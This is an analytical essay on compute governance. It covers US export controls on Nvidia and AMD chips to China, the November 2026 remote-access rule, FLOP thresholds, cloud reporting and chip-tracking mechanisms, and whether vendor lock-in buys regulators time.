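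The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a later version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

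Congress may soon tighten the rules. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips.

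Until November, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule to prevent this. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US companies.

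The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives nearly the same number. At 40% utilization, these chips would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. A Chinese lab could therefore match the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Flash within the limit in a little over three months, or that of V4-Pro in about a year. The limit prevents fast training of the largest models, but a lab willing to wait could still train a fairly large one.

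The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had told companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also backed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

### Training-compute thresholds

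A training-compute threshold applies extra rules to a model once its training passes a certain number of FLOPs. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk. Such a threshold depends on paradigm lock-in, since it is useful only while most strong models are trained with the same kind of arithmetic and need a lot of it. It doesn't depend on Nvidia, because a FLOP counts the same on any company's chip.

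Changes within the paradigm can also weaken a compute threshold. Huawei's Pangu Ultra from 2025 used 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in pre-training, just above the EU's threshold, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro from 2026 used 0.97 × 10²⁵, just below it. V4-Pro has about twelve times as many weights but uses only a small share of them for each token. A mixture-of-experts design can therefore keep a very large model under a threshold that a much smaller dense model exceeds, even though both run on chips built for dense matrices.

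### Reporting by cloud providers

Most AI developers rent their chips, so a government can learn a lot from the companies that own them. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud providers check who their customers are and report very large training runs. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres that can train large models, so a regulator would deal with only a few companies. That concentration comes from the cost of building and running data centres, and it would remain if all three replaced their Nvidia chips with their own.

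An October 2023 US executive order required companies to report large computing clusters to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The new remote-access rule brings back some customer checks for another purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything.

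Paradigm lock-in helps a little with this kind of reporting. A provider that sees thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks can guess that a customer is training a large model, but an unfamiliar learning method might not produce the same pattern. Reporting also misses companies that train on their own chips unless the law covers them separately.

### Mechanisms built into chips

Mechanisms built into chips depend most on vendor lock-in, because they work only if buyers keep choosing chips that contain them. The simplest kind reports a chip's location. A server can check the report by timing the chip's reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This timing check works on any kind of processor and doesn't rely on dense matrix multiplication.

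The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips abroad. In March 2026 a trade group that includes Nvidia called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are.

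The bill would let regulators find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027, under which every advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. That would give a government far more power over each chip and give foreign buyers a stronger reason to avoid chips with the mechanism.

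In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls in the US Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Even so, a mechanism that helps the US enforce its rules gives China an argument for using Huawei's chips instead.

### Does lock-in buy regulators time?

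One argument for relying on lock-in is that it gives regulators time. A country that loses access to Nvidia's chips has to design its own and find a factory that can make them. The new chips need their own software, which programmers improve mostly by running large models on the chips. If the chips compute in an unusual way, researchers also need new algorithms. Each part is hard to develop without the others, so even a rich government can't replace everything at once. Meanwhile, other governments can write safety rules or negotiate agreements.

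DeepSeek's reported failure to train a model on Ascend, despite Huawei's help, supports the software part of the argument. The algorithm part is weaker, because Huawei and China Telecom could keep the transformer and backpropagation for their large training runs on Ascend. Paradigm lock-in makes chips easier for regulators to measure, but it also makes them easier to replace, because a competitor knows what to build and which models will run on it. Lock-in would delay competitors longer if every new chip needed its own learning algorithm, but regulators would then find it much harder to write a single threshold.

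### Export controls can pay for a second ecosystem

The controls themselves may also make the delay temporary. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to spend its money elsewhere, and some of that money pays for Huawei's next chip and its CANN software. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which countries build separate supply chains, among the risks of governing AI through computing power.

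Washington approved 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, which suggests how much demand is at stake. A 5-nanometre design costs an estimated $540 million, or about $610 per chip when spread over that many chips, a small part of the price of a data-centre accelerator. Chinese companies might not have bought all the approved chips, and they wouldn't replace each one with an Ascend, but the market is clearly large enough to cover the cost of a chip design and a lot of software.

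In Arthur's model, a second ecosystem could grow without threatening the main one. Suppose each adoption adds 0.2 to a technology's value, A is far ahead of B, and a government forbids 20 of the next 100 buyers to choose A. Those 20 buy B and raise its value by 4, while the other 80 buy A and raise its value by 16. B falls further behind, so buyers with a free choice still prefer A. But B becomes more useful to the buyers barred from A, so the ban hurts them less than it did at first.

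In the model, those buyers would return to A if the government then lifted the ban. This is the usual argument for selling China a slightly weaker Nvidia chip, since Chinese engineers would keep writing CUDA code. But the sale also gives China more computing power immediately. China's government might keep supporting its own chips anyway, because it wants to be independent of American suppliers. That could explain why none of the approved chips had shipped by May, but so could delays in Washington.

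Huawei launched its Ascend 910 training chip in 2019, after the United States had restricted sales to the company but three years before the controls of October 2022. The 2022 controls therefore did not create the second ecosystem on their own, but they probably brought Ascend new customers, including DeepSeek, whose engineers now write libraries for it. It is hard to say how much of that work would have happened without the controls.

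Software doesn't solve the manufacturing problem, however. Good kernels can get more work out of each Ascend chip, but Huawei still needs a factory to make the chips, and US allies restrict China's access to the best equipment. The Match Act would tighten those limits, although Congress has softened it. Eastland reports that ASML and other companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them. The controls depend mainly on China being unable to make enough advanced chips. As long as that remains true, they could continue to limit its computing power long after vendor lock-in has weakened there.

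### Could ordinary chips get around the rules?

Another objection is that some AI methods might not need specialised accelerators. SLIDE trained one very sparse network faster on a CPU than standard software did on a GPU. If a method like that worked for frontier models, developers could use ordinary servers or buy used CPUs, and a regulator would have far more machines and sellers to watch. FLOP thresholds would also be less reliable, because SLIDE saves time by skipping most of the arithmetic.

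So far there is little sign of this. SLIDE never spread to ordinary language models. Exporters would have trouble controlling sales of ordinary CPUs, but dense training on them would be hard to hide because it would take a very large cluster. Going by peak speed, matching 750 H100s would take about 570,000 of Intel's 2015 Haswell chips. At 150 watts each, they would draw about 86 megawatts, while the H100 servers would need about 1 megawatt. Newer CPUs are much faster, partly because some have matrix units, but regulators can rate those units in TPP as well.

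Dangerous models that need little computing power are a more immediate problem. Sastry and colleagues mention narrow systems of this kind, perhaps for military use, and say other rules have to deal with them. They also point out that a copy of a finished model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Models bound to a particular device would be harder to spread, but today's models are files that anyone who obtains them can copy.

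### Rules that go out of date or protect Nvidia

Rules based on current chips need frequent revision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the October 2022 rules after a year, and the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed them again. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it with the November 2026 rule.

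TPP is also a poor measure of a chip's value for serving a few users quickly, though it is a reasonable one for training. It counts arithmetic speed and ignores memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model generates text for one user. A chip with an H100's memory and a tenth of its arithmetic speed could generate that text just as fast, but it would have a tenth of the TPP. Regulators can add a limit on memory bandwidth, but they would then have to revise two numbers as chips improve.

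Some rules could also strengthen Nvidia's position. If a tracking mechanism cost $10 million to design and test, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip for a company that sells 10,000 chips, but only $2 for a company that sells 5 million. If regulators accepted Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as proof of compliance but had no equivalent for other chips, buyers would have another reason to stay with Nvidia.

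The November rule already treats some chip designers better than others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers in Taiwan and many countries allied with the United States can qualify as authorized, but those based in Israel, for example, can't, so Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption. A start-up with an unusual design could lose months this way.

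Governments can reduce this effect by specifying the result they want instead of a particular product. The Chip Security Act partly does this, because it allows inspections and company declarations as well as signals from the chip. A small company could start with inspections and add a built-in mechanism once it sells enough chips to cover the cost.

Governments also have conflicting aims. Sastry and colleagues note that competition authorities have looked for ways to get more companies into the markets for chips and cloud computing. If they succeed, prices may fall and labs will depend less on Nvidia, but safety regulators will have more companies to supervise. This would make little difference to FLOP thresholds, but a mechanism built into chips would need the cooperation of every new chipmaker. A government that relies on such a mechanism therefore has a reason to prefer a market with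 few suppliers.
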